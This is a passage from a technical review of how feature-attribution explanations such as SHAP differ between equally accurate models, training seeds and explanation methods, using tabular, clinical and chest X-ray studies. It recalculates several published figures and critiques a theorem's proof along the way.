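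The researchers kept only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, on average 68.3% of them. For each case, they computed every model's SHAP values and the Spearman correlation ρ between those values for each of the ten pairs of models. They report 93,510 correlations, ten per case, so they compared 9,351 cases, or about 130 per dataset and seed. They must therefore have sampled the larger test sets.

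| Pair of models | Mean ρ |
|---|---|
| Two boosting models | 0.712 to 0.734 |
| Random forest and a boosting model | 0.587 to 0.612 |
| Logistic regression and a tree ensemble | 0.398 to 0.425 |

The mean ρ was 0.676 for pairs of tree ensembles and 0.415 for pairs of a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. This difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. (The six tree pairs in the detailed results average 0.660, a small discrepancy with no explanation in the paper.) Of all pairs, 35.4% had a ρ below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement, and 18.0% had a ρ below 0.3.

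Agreement varies a lot around these averages. A random tree pair agrees more closely than a random tree-linear pair only about 75% of the time. On 20 of the datasets, 55.6% of tree-linear pairs had agreement below 0.5. If that share was similar on all 24, about 22% of tree pairs must also have been below 0.5.

A low ρ would matter little if the models agreed on the leading features and differed only on the rest, so the researchers compared the three most important features in each explanation. At least one of the three differed in 76.8% of all pairs and in 87.6% of tree-linear pairs. This standard is strict, because one mismatch is enough to count. With eight features, as in the diabetes data, two random top-3 lists would differ 98% of the time and share no features 18% of the time. With 60 features, they would share none 86% of the time. Only 8.0% of the pairs in the study shared none of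 their top three features, while most shared one or two.

A smaller comparison added neural networks and a second type of linear model.

| Families compared | Mean ρ | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

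Feature attributions agree clearly more between two linear models or two trees than between models from different families, but only slightly more between two neural networks than between a neural network and a tree. The neural network result is a large exception to the claim in the paper's title. The paper concedes that its account of model families does not cover this result, and attributes it to chance in how neural networks train.

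### Income and reoffending

The paper illustrates the disagreement with two datasets outside medicine. The Adult dataset uses American census records to predict whether a person has a high income. The researchers took 200 people to whom XGBoost and the logistic regression gave the same label. For 99.5% of them, at least one of the top three features differed between the models. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. A fairness audit could therefore flag sex in one model and not in the other.

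The two lists differ less than they appear to, because the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife" and so partly records a person's sex. How the researchers coded the categories may also matter. If they turned occupations into arbitrary numbers, a logistic regression could make little use of them, while a tree could still separate one group from another.

COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, and the dataset covers 7,214 defendants. The paper prints the attributions of two models for one defendant whom all five models rated as high risk. Each list has five features, so two features appear in only one list. Ranking a missing feature last gives the following:

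| Feature | XGBoost | Rank | Logistic regression | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | missing | 6 | 4 |
| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 | 4 |
| Race | missing | 6 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210 = 0.66, but the paper gives 0.30. Ranking the missing features last is reasonable because the printed weights in each list add up to 1. Leaving those features out gives 0.60, which is still twice the published figure. By the paper's standard, these two explanations agree moderately. The leading feature changes from prior convictions to age, which would matter to the defendant, but the example does not show the severe disagreement that the paper reports.

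### Why trees and linear models might disagree

The proposed cause is interaction between features, where the effect of one depends on the value of another. A tree can represent an interaction by, for example, splitting on blood pressure only among patients with an infection. A logistic regression has a single weight for each feature, so it cannot represent an interaction unless an analyst adds it by hand.

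Suppose that infection, low blood pressure and old age each occur in half of all patients, independently of each other. A tree model starts from a risk of death of 0.15, adds 0.20 for old age, and adds 0.50 if infection and low blood pressure occur together. The linear model that best fits these risks, by least squares, is

0.025 + 0.25 infection + 0.25 low blood pressure + 0.20 old age.

With a threshold of 0.5, both models classify patients as high-risk exactly when they have an infection and low blood pressure, so the models agree on every label. For an old patient with an infection and normal blood pressure, the tree gives a risk of 0.35 and the linear model gives 0.475. The average risk is 0.375 in both models.

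| | Infection | Blood pressure | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model | 0.0625 | −0.1875 | 0.10 | −0.025 |
| Linear model | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the tree model, learning about the infection before the blood pressure raises the expected risk by 0.125. Learning about it afterward changes nothing, because infection adds no risk in this model when blood pressure is normal. Infection's attribution is the average of these two changes, 0.0625. The linear model adds the same amount for infection at any blood pressure. The main reason for a higher risk is therefore old age in the tree model and infection in the linear model, and ρ between the signed attributions is 0.5.

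The paper generalises this into a theorem. Suppose that the true relationship between features and outcome contains an interaction of strength α between two features. As the training data grow, the theorem says, the correlation between the attributions of two tree models that predict the same labels approaches 1. The correlation between a tree model and a linear model stays at or below

1 − c|α|,

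where c is some positive constant. More data would then never close the gap between the families. The condition is that at least one interaction exists, along with some technical requirements, such as that the two features are not perfectly correlated.

The proof has four steps. The first derives the linear model's attributions, w_j(x_j − E[X_j]), each of which depends only on its own feature. The second is the claim that a tree model's attributions also depend on other features when features interact. The third is the claim that two tree models with the same predictions must have the same attributions. The fourth is the claim that the interaction changes the sign of some attributions between the tree and the linear model, which keeps the rank correlation below 1.

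### Gaps in the proof

The proof starts from the conditional version of SHAP but then uses overall averages, so its first step requires independent features. The resulting formula also holds only on the scale where the model is linear, which for logistic regression is the log odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works through a closely related model, probit regression, in which a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature on the linear scale but on all the other features as well on the probability scale. Explanations of a logistic regression's predicted probabilities therefore do show interactions.

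A more serious problem is that the proof infers that the models' scores agree from the fact that their labels agree. Two tree models could put the same patients in the high-risk class while one predicts risks near 0.6 and the other near 0.9, so the third step fails unless SHAP is explaining the labels rather than the scores.

The same problem affects the comparison between model families. In the example above, the linear model's predicted risk is off by 0.125 for every patient, although no label changes. If the two models had agreed on the risk for all eight possible types of patient, they would have been the same function, with the same marginal SHAP values regardless of model family. The interaction changes the attributions because it changes the scores. An interaction strong enough to reorder an explanation is therefore likely to show up in a calibration check or in the AUC, which weakens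 the claim that the models were tied.

The third step also wrongly assumes that if two lists of attributions converge, their rank correlation must approach 1. If several features have no effect, their attributions all shrink towards zero, but their order remains a matter of chance, however much data there are. In a dataset with many irrelevant features, ρ could therefore stay well below 1 even for two nearly identical models.

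Some of the difference between the families may come from curved effects of single features rather than from interactions. Trees, unlike linear models, can fit such curves, as they did for white cell counts in the hospital mortality study. The paper says that tree and linear models could represent the same relationships if there were no interactions, but that would also require each feature's effect to be linear.

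The paper's main evidence for its mechanism is that agreement falls as the number of features rises (r = −0.251). As an example, it compares a banknote dataset with 4 features, where 12.3% of pairs had a ρ below 0.5, with a text dataset with 856 features, where 61.4% did. But the number of features is a poor measure of interaction, and these two datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would limit each XGBoost tree to a single split, which rules out interactions but still allows nonlinear effects. If the attributions then became much closer to those of the logistic regression, interactions would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

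### A loose tie and a control without variation

Mean accuracy was 0.827 for XGBoost, 0.825 for CatBoost, 0.823 for LightGBM and 0.818 for the random forest, but 0.792 for the logistic regression. The paper treats all five as members of one Rashomon set. The tree ensembles are close to each other, but including the logistic regression requires a tolerance of at least 0.035. The families that disagree most are thus also the ones that differ most in performance. Even a gap of 0.035 is only an average, and the logistic regression may have matched XGBoost on some datasets and done far worse on others. The most useful result would be the mean ρ on the datasets where the two really tied. (The accuracies themselves are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also lists one accuracy for each dataset, and these average 0.90, more than any of the five models achieved.)

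In a further experiment on 20 datasets, the researchers tried to rule out chance in training. They trained every model on the same cases and compared XGBoost with logistic regression and with a copy of itself trained with a different seed. The mean ρ between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369, and ρ was below 0.5 for 61.9% of these pairs. Between the two copies of XGBoost, the mean was exactly 1.000, with a standard deviation of 0.000. The researchers call this their central empirical result and conclude that the whole gap is due to the model family.

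But with default settings, changing the seed almost certainly changed nothing. XGBoost can train each tree on a random sample of the cases and features, but according to its documentation, the sampling rates are all 1 by default, so every tree uses all the data. The researchers used default settings in their main study. If they also used them here, they compared a model with an identical copy, and a correlation of 1.000 was guaranteed.

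The same goes for logistic regression, which also reached 1.000 with itself. Its usual training objective has a single best solution, so a different seed leads to the same weights. The control shows that the explanation method added no noise to XGBoost's attributions, but not how much attributions vary within a family when training varies. The 0.73 between XGBoost and LightGBM and the 0.55 between neural networks are better evidence on that point.

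Equally accurate models can have different explanations even when they belong to the same family. To audit Amazon's product rankings without access to its system, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, trained models to imitate it. Two random forests with different settings both had an accuracy of 0.69. In one, the leading features under SHAP were the product's reviews and whether the brand was Amazon's own, but the importances were different in the other. This difference cannot be due to model family, though Rawal and colleagues use it to promote an explanation method of their own.

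### Whether the SHAP values were comparable

Like Stenwig and colleagues, the researchers used different SHAP estimators for different models. For the tree ensembles they used TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm. For the logistic regression they used KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator, with 1,000 samples per case. Both methods compute Shapley values, but their default settings differ in three ways that could lower the agreement between the model families.

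The first is the output scale. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeSHAP by default explains the log odds for XGBoost and LightGBM, and the predicted probability for a scikit-learn random forest. KernelSHAP explains whatever output the user supplies, which for a logistic regression is often the probability. The paper's description of its experiments does not specify the scale.

Changing the scale can change the order of the features. For example, if a patient's log odds start at −2 and three features add 4, 1 and −1.1, the third feature has a larger effect than the second on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the three Shapley values are 0.73, 0.13 and −0.11, so the second feature ranks above the third. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found a similar change in the overall order of important features in a real model.

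However, scale is probably not the main cause of the gap. If the researchers kept the defaults and explained the logistic regression's probabilities, its attributions were on the same scale as the random forest's. Yet those two models agreed less than any other pair, with a mean ρ of 0.398.

The second difference is how the methods treat unknown features. If the user supplies no background data, TreeSHAP follows the tree, and at a split on an unknown feature it takes both branches, weighted by the number of training cases in each. The result then depends on the order of the splits. For example, suppose that a model gives a risk of 1 to patients with both high urea and high creatinine, and 0 to everyone else. Of all patients, 40% have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each one alone. One tree splits on urea first, the other on creatinine. For a patient with both, the expected outputs are:

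| Known features | Urea split first | Creatinine split first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Urea | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first tree, urea gets (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 and creatinine gets 0.15. In the second tree the values are swapped, although both trees give every patient the same risk. With background data, the marginal version would give 0.3 to each feature in both trees.

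*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that this version of TreeSHAP can rank features differently in two trees that compute the same function. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a feature's attributions even have opposite signs. If the 2026 study used this version, the theorem is wrong that tree models with equal predictions have equal attributions, even for models that agree on every score. Some of the disagreement among the study's tree ensembles could then also come from the explanation method.

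The third difference affects datasets with many features. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelSHAP since version 0.47 keeps only ten features by default and sets the attributions of the rest to zero. The older default also selected features when there were many. If all but the ten largest of 60 different attributions are set to zero, the correlation between the original list and the new one is only 0.65, even though both describe the same model. With 856 features, it is 0.19.

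Eighteen of the 24 datasets have more than ten features. Agreement between trees and linear models fell to 0.287 in datasets with more than 50 features, which the researchers attributed to interactions. If they kept KernelSHAP's defaults, some of that drop is an artefact. This artefact is small for datasets with 20 features, where the same calculation gives 0.94, so it cannot explain the whole gap between the model families.

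The researchers also checked the sampling noise in KernelSHAP. Repeated runs on one model had a variance of 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models, so sampling noise is not the main source of the differences in attribution values. It could still affect feature ranks, because very small errors can reorder features whose attributions are close to zero.

A test with LIME avoids some of these problems because LIME explains every model in the same way, by sampling its outputs. On five datasets, the mean ρ was 0.658 for tree pairs and 0.580 for tree-linear pairs. The gap of 0.078 was less than a third of the 0.261 found with SHAP, because agreement between trees and linear models was much higher than with SHAP while agreement between trees was about the same.

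We would expect this pattern if the different SHAP estimators caused part of the original gap. Another possible explanation, which the paper suggests, is that LIME hides some of the differences between families because it fits a linear model around each case. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the five datasets have only 5 to 20 features each and the paper gives no SHAP gap for the same five. The results show that the direction of the difference does not depend on SHAP, though its size may.

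### A reliability score for individual cases

The theorem compares families on average and cannot identify the individual cases for which an explanation is unstable. The paper proposes a reliability score for this purpose. For k models that give case x the same label, it is the mean correlation over all pairs:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φ_i(x), φ_j(x)),

where the sum runs over the pairs with i < j, and φ_i(x) is the list of attributions from model i. A score above 0.7 means that the explanation is probably stable and can be reported. Between 0.5 and 0.7 it is tentative, and below 0.5 nobody should present a single model's explanation as the definitive reason for the prediction.

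To validate the score, the researchers computed it from four of the models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It did in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5, which suggests that the score helps predict how another model would explain the same case. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds come from the same datasets as the validation, so they may work less well elsewhere.

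A bigger weakness is that the score depends on which models go into it. The study's average correlations make it possible to calculate a typical score for different selections:

| Models included | Average score | Category |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost | 0.72 | Stable |
| All five models | 0.57 | Tentative |
| XGBoost and logistic regression | 0.43 | Unreliable |

Each row covers the same cases, so a developer who compared only boosting models could report stable explanations without changing the model in use. The validation has the same weakness because its five models come from two families, and four of them are tree ensembles. A high score among tree models does not guarantee agreement with an untested neural network.

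Any error in the correlations also affects the score. The paper gives the COMPAS defendant a score of 0.38. Replacing the published correlation of 0.30 for one of the ten pairs with the recalculated 0.66 raises the score to 0.42. The defendant would still be in the lowest category, but readers cannot check the other nine correlations because the paper does not report them.

### An earlier study with a common explanation method

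Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, had already measured disagreement between similar models with a design that avoids several of these problems. They used three datasets on credit and insurance risk. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, a mix of logistic regressions and two types of neural network, using 408 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then kept the 36 models with the highest AUC, about 3%.

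They estimated Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same method and the same random samples for every model. Two models that agreed everywhere would therefore get identical explanations, so any difference in the attributions had to come from the models.

Brunet and colleagues counted two kinds of disagreement. Two explanations disagree on the top three if they name different features or give a shared feature different signs. They contradict each other if a feature in the top five of either explanation raises the risk in one model and lowers it in the other. For each dataset, a second set of 100 models shared the same design, settings and training data and differed only in the random seed.

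| | Credit card | Consumer credit | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 disagreement, 36 best models | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| Top-3 disagreement, seed only | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Top-5 contradiction, 36 best models | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| Top-5 contradiction, seed only | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

These figures are for explanations that compare each person with a sample of other applicants. Comparing each person with the average applicant gave broadly similar results. The contradictions are the most worrying result for anyone who acts on an explanation. For example, an applicant's existing credit lines might count as an advantage in one model and as a drawback in a nearly equivalent one.

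Contradictions were much more common among the 36 best models than among models that differed only in their random seed. This is consistent with the choice of model mattering more than chance in training, but it does not isolate the effect of model family, because the 36 models also differed in their settings and in the part of the data used for training. Selecting the top 3% also does not set a limit on how much the models can differ in performance, although Brunet and colleagues checked on separate data that none performed unusually badly.

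If a lender accepted half of all applicants, two models from the same set would give different decisions for between 4.35% and 12.7% of them, depending on the dataset and the set. Some differences between explanations therefore accompany differences in predictions, but the difference in predicted risk was not a good guide to where explanations would differ. In two of the datasets, it had almost no correlation with how well the models' top five features matched. In the third, the top features matched less well when the predicted risks differed more, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58.

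According to Brunet and colleagues, this happens because an attribution depends on the shape of a model's function as well as its value for one person. Two functions can cross at a point where one is rising and the other is falling. The models then give that person the same risk but predict different effects from changing a feature. Brunet and colleagues found such points when they trained neural networks on two invented features. The best networks all had accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%.

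Even two linear models can contradict each other without any interaction. For ridge regression with independent features that have a mean of zero, Brunet and colleagues show that every model within ε of the lowest loss has a weight for feature k in the interval

θ_k* ± √( ε / (mean of x_k² + a) ),

where θ_k* is the weight in the best model and a is the penalty on large weights. If the feature has a variance of 1, the penalty is negligible and ε is 0.01, the interval extends 0.1 in each direction. A weight of 0.05 could then just as well be negative, and a change of sign in the weight reverses the attribution for every patient. A weight of 0.5 could not change sign. Features that matter little are therefore the most likely to contradict each other, and a published explanation that lists many of them will contain more unstable signs than one that lists a few.

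The best-supported finding of the 24-dataset study is that tree ensembles agreed more with each other than with a logistic regression. This appeared in nearly every dataset under SHAP and, more weakly, under LIME. The size of the difference is uncertain, and neither interactions nor model family has been isolated as the cause. A clinical paper that finds the same leading features in XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost has compared three very similar methods, so their agreement is weak evidence that an equally accurate model from another family would rank the same features first.

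## Chest X-ray networks retrained with different settings

In the 24-dataset comparison, the explanations of two neural networks agreed hardly more than those of a neural network and a tree. A difference in explanations between architectures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much explanations differ between two training runs of the same architecture.

### Telling two networks apart by their explanations

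Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured this on chest X-rays. From MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 images, they kept the 77,483 with a label for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), of which 47.2% were positive. They took DenseNet-121, a deep image network already trained on other images, and trained it further on the X-rays. They repeated this training with the same images and architecture, changing only the random seed or the order of the images. They also ran less computationally demanding tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they varied the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) as well.

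To compare two networks, Watson and colleagues computed both networks' attributions for the same test images. They then trained a logistic regression to identify which network an attribution came from. If its accuracy is M, the separability of the two networks is

S = 2 |M − 0.5|,

and the consistency of an architecture is C = 1 − the average of S over all pairs. If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and C is 1. If it is always right, C is 0.

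Most results use SHAP, but the researchers also applied Integrated Gradients to some networks. This method changes a reference image step by step into the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total change by the network's average sensitivity to that pixel along the way.

| Model | Images | Attribution method | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% ± 1.1 | 0.33 |
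| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% ± 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Three DenseNets voting | X-rays | SHAP | 80.8% ± 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 99.0% ± 0.6 | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 99.4% ± 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 99.1% ± 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 94.1% ± 0.6 | 0.94 |

A consistency of 0.33 means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time, not that a third of the explanation stayed the same. The figure comes from a few networks that differed only in their random seed.

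Watson and colleagues contrast the 33% for deep networks with 94% for kernel methods, but the kernel method, a support vector machine, only classified digits. On the same digits, the neural networks scored between 0 and 0.22, so the fair comparison is even more lopsided. However, the support vector machine's score says little about the quality of its explanations. Its training problem has a single best solution, as logistic regression's does, so a new seed or data order should return the same model. It was also the least accurate model on the digits. (Its accuracy still varied by 0.6 points between runs. That should not happen if training finishes on identical data, so something else may have differed.)

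### What the consistency score can miss

The score measures whether two sets of explanations are distinguishable, which is not the same as whether they disagree about what matters. Suppose that each feature's attribution varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other features, and that its average differs by 0.1 between two networks. With d features, the best linear classifier then has an accuracy of

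M = Φ(0.05 √d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 8 features, M is 0.56 and the consistency is 0.89. With the 784 pixels of a digit, M is 0.92 and the consistency is 0.16, although no single attribution differs more than before. Scores for datasets with different numbers of features are therefore not comparable, and a low score does not prove that the leading features changed.

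Consistency can also be too high. The two invented kidney models rank urea and creatinine in opposite orders, yet their consistency would be about 1 if patients' values were spread symmetrically around the average. A large attribution to urea suggests model A whether it is positive or negative, but a logistic regression can't give the same feature both a positive and a negative weight, so it would do no better than guessing which model an attribution came from.

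The choice of measure affects the consistency score in practice too. For four of the digit networks, Watson and colleagues also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Subtracting it from 1 gives consistencies of 0.18 to 0.27, while the classifier gives 0.04 to 0.05.

Some of the disagreement between attributions on the X-rays probably comes from different predictions, because the researchers did not restrict the comparison to images that both networks classified alike. Two networks that are each wrong on 24.3% of images could give different labels to up to 48.7% of the images.

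Noise in SHAP is a less likely cause, because Integrated Gradients does not depend on random samples of the features and was even less consistent. Watson and colleagues also measured how faithful the explanations were to each network and how much they changed under small changes to the image. Consistency had a correlation of only 0.4 with the first measure and −0.3 with the second. An analyst who thoroughly checks one network's explanations would therefore learn little about whether a retrained network would give the same ones.

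In three example X-rays, the networks' attributions differ in the lungs, the heart and the background. Watson and colleagues suspect that each network learned its own accidental correlations. This is plausible for the background, but neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a network can shift weight between them while still relying on the same part of the body. Adding up the attributions within each lung region would show how much of the disagreement would matter to a radiologist.

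### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

Differences between pixel attributions may matter because retrained networks often behave differently on some of the images a hospital might give them, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. To detect underspecification, they trained a model many times, checked that the versions tied on ordinary test data, and then ran stress tests. A stress test might measure performance in a subgroup or on data from a new source, or change the input in a way that should not affect the prediction.

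One of their medical examples is a genetic score for pressure in the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so the score needs only one variant from each cluster, and the choice within a cluster is largely arbitrary. Scores based on different choices had similar errors for British people outside the training data, but the errors differed more from score to score for people the study classed as "non-British".

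Neural networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs performed equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks trained to predict acute kidney injury from health records responded differently from one another when the researchers altered the timing of the records.

These tests compare predictions, not attributions, but they help interpret the X-ray results. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both evaluate a network on artificial inputs, such as partly masked or faded images. Like the two kidney models, two networks can agree on every real case but disagree on artificial ones. They might also disagree on images from a new scanner, or they might disagree only on images that no patient could produce. The consistency score cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a stress test on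 images from another hospital could.

### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Watson and colleagues found similar consistency whichever setting they changed. Apicella and colleagues tested this more carefully with their pools of 100 networks. In one pool only the initial weights varied, in another only the order of the training data, in a third only which units dropout switched off, and in a fourth all three. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets, none of them clinical.

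The mean accuracies of the pools were very close. On a dataset of spoken letters, with the smallest batch size, they were 86.2% when the initial weights varied, 86.4% when the data order varied and 86.3% when dropout varied. The researchers then measured how many of their leading features two networks shared when both put a case in the same class. On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally shared the fewest. Changing everything at once had about the same effect as changing the initial weights. The pattern was the same for four attribution methods.

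The differences between the sources were smaller on images. This may be because the image networks had a different architecture from the tabular ones, though the experiment cannot confirm it. Apicella and colleagues suggest that it may be partly because chance agreement is more likely when the top 10% of features is 307 image values rather than a few columns. That explanation seems weaker, because two random top-10% lists share 10% of their entries on average, whatever their length.

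If initial weights matter most, the X-ray study may understate how much explanations differ between equally accurate models. Its DenseNets all started from pre-trained weights, so the only initial weights that varied with the seed were presumably those of the new final layer. Explanations could differ more between networks trained from scratch.

Fixing every seed makes a training run repeatable, which helps others check the work, but the explanation is still arbitrary because another seed would have produced an equally accurate network with a different explanation.

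### Training networks to agree

Watson and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (2022). Their explanation ensemble consists of ten networks with different seeds or data orders, and its prediction is the average of theirs. While the networks train, a small extra network called a discriminator learns to identify which of the ten an attribution came from. The ten networks minimise

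Σ_i [ CE(m_i(x), y) − β CE(D(E_i(x)), i) ],

where CE is the cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. The first term is the error of network m_i on the outcome y. The second is the error of the discriminator D when it sees that network's attributions E_i(x). Because of the minus sign, the networks gain by making the discriminator fail. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how much this counts.

The researchers tested the method on six tasks with tabular data. HbA1c is a blood test for long-term sugar levels.

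| Task | Consistency, single network | Consistency, ensemble | Performance, single network | Performance, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant breast tumour | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Raised HbA1c | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1% | 72.3% |
| HbA1c level | 0.53 | 0.60 | R² 0.59 | R² 0.55 |
| Death in MIMIC-IV | 0.02 | 0.10 | AUC 0.78 | AUC 0.77 |
| Type of DNA | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Kingdom of an organism | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3% | 89.1% |

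Watson and colleagues report an average improvement in consistency of 124%. This is the mean of six percentages, and the two largest, 262% and 315%, are for the tasks with the lowest starting values. Average consistency rose from 0.30 to 0.49, an increase of 61%. Consistency remained very low for mortality, the only intensive care task.

The ensemble for raised HbA1c was the most consistent but also lost the most accuracy. Watson and colleagues describe all the losses as within 10% and worth accepting, but this one is nearly 11 percentage points. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks stayed at 83.2% accuracy on the same task, so the loss comes from the new training method, not from averaging. The ensemble trained with the new method is therefore no longer as accurate as the network it would replace, and its explanations may be more consistent partly because it uses less of the information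 in the data. Watson and colleagues note that networks that ignored their inputs would fool the discriminator completely.

Training also did not really make the ten networks consistent with one another. When Watson and colleagues picked one at random for the HbA1c task, consistency was 0.26, compared with 0.59 for ordinary networks. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over retrained models, which does not require a discriminator.

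### Rerunning SHAP on a fixed model

An explanation can also change when the model does not. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* separates this effect from that of training by using one random seed for training and another for SHAP. It uses a diabetes dataset with 392 patients and three larger datasets on credit and income, with 8 to 16 features each. For each test case, the paper runs the general-purpose SHAP estimator five times on the same trained model, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare. Each run fills in the unknown features from a new random sample of 100 training cases.

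The least stable results came from a transformer, a type of neural network, adapted to tabular data. The set of its three leading features differed in 24% to 30% of pairs on three of the datasets, including diabetes, and in 49% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. The top feature differed in 43% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 6% on diabetes.

The researchers then varied the training seed and kept SHAP's seed fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. This may be because more training data makes the models more alike, while SHAP still relies on a sample of 100 cases.

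A common way to check stability is to measure the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences). By this measure the attributions barely changed, and the share of pairs whose distance exceeded the researchers' threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

The attributions of one loan applicant help to explain why. Over five runs, the median attributions of four leading features were 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. Suppose that another run gave the same features 0.042, 0.038, 0.055 and 0.050. The top two features would have swapped places with the next two, but the distance would be only

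√(0.013² + 0.012² + 0.013² + 0.012²) = 0.025.

The threshold for this dataset is about 0.13, the typical distance between two random ways of dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. When several features have similar attributions, small changes can reorder them. The applicant's actual explanations were just as unstable. The model gave a 94% probability of bad credit, but no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

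The contrast between 0% and 49% is partly due to the thresholds. Any change in the top three exceeded the rank threshold, but the distance threshold required a large change. The 43% for the top feature is more convincing because it does not depend on a threshold.

Increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of pairs with a different top three on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. For diabetes, using all 313 training cases reduced the share to about zero.

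Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data is riskier because it can make the explanation stable by changing what it measures. The researchers grouped the training cases into 100 clusters and used the cluster centres as background. Repeated runs then agreed closely, but on Give Me Some Credit their top three features usually differed from those obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples.

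### Changing the explanation method

Applying two explanation methods to the same model introduces another source of disagreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought attribution values were not comparable between methods. They looked at whether the leading features, their order and their signs matched.

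Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is top-k overlap, while rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position. For k = 3, the two kidney models have a feature agreement of 1, because there are only three features, but a rank agreement of 1/3, because only age has the same rank in both.

In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study did not include clinicians, who can compare an explanation with the patient.

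Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, applied these measures to records from two Australian hospitals. The two tasks were to predict a warning of deterioration within eight hours among adults on a ward, and to predict whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network, running each algorithm five times. They explained XGBoost with SHAP, and the neural network with both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs.

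The methods agreed on a patient's top feature in 84% of cases for deterioration and 55% for readmission. They agreed on the top two features, in any order, in only 20% of cases for deterioration and less than 1% for readmission. The model and the explanation method often changed together, so these figures combine the effects of both. The published top-five lists from the first run make it possible to separate the two effects, at least for the models' overall behaviour.

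| What changed | Deterioration: shared features | Deterioration: same position | Readmission: shared features | Readmission: same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method only (SHAP or Deep Taylor, same network) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Model only (neural network or XGBoost, both SHAP) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In this small sample, changing the explanation method mattered about as much as changing the model.

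A shorter companion paper, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023), shows that feature rankings also depend on the network's design. Brankovic and colleagues used a convolutional network on the deterioration data, and Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked the patient's level of consciousness first. That feature was not in the top five for the other network.

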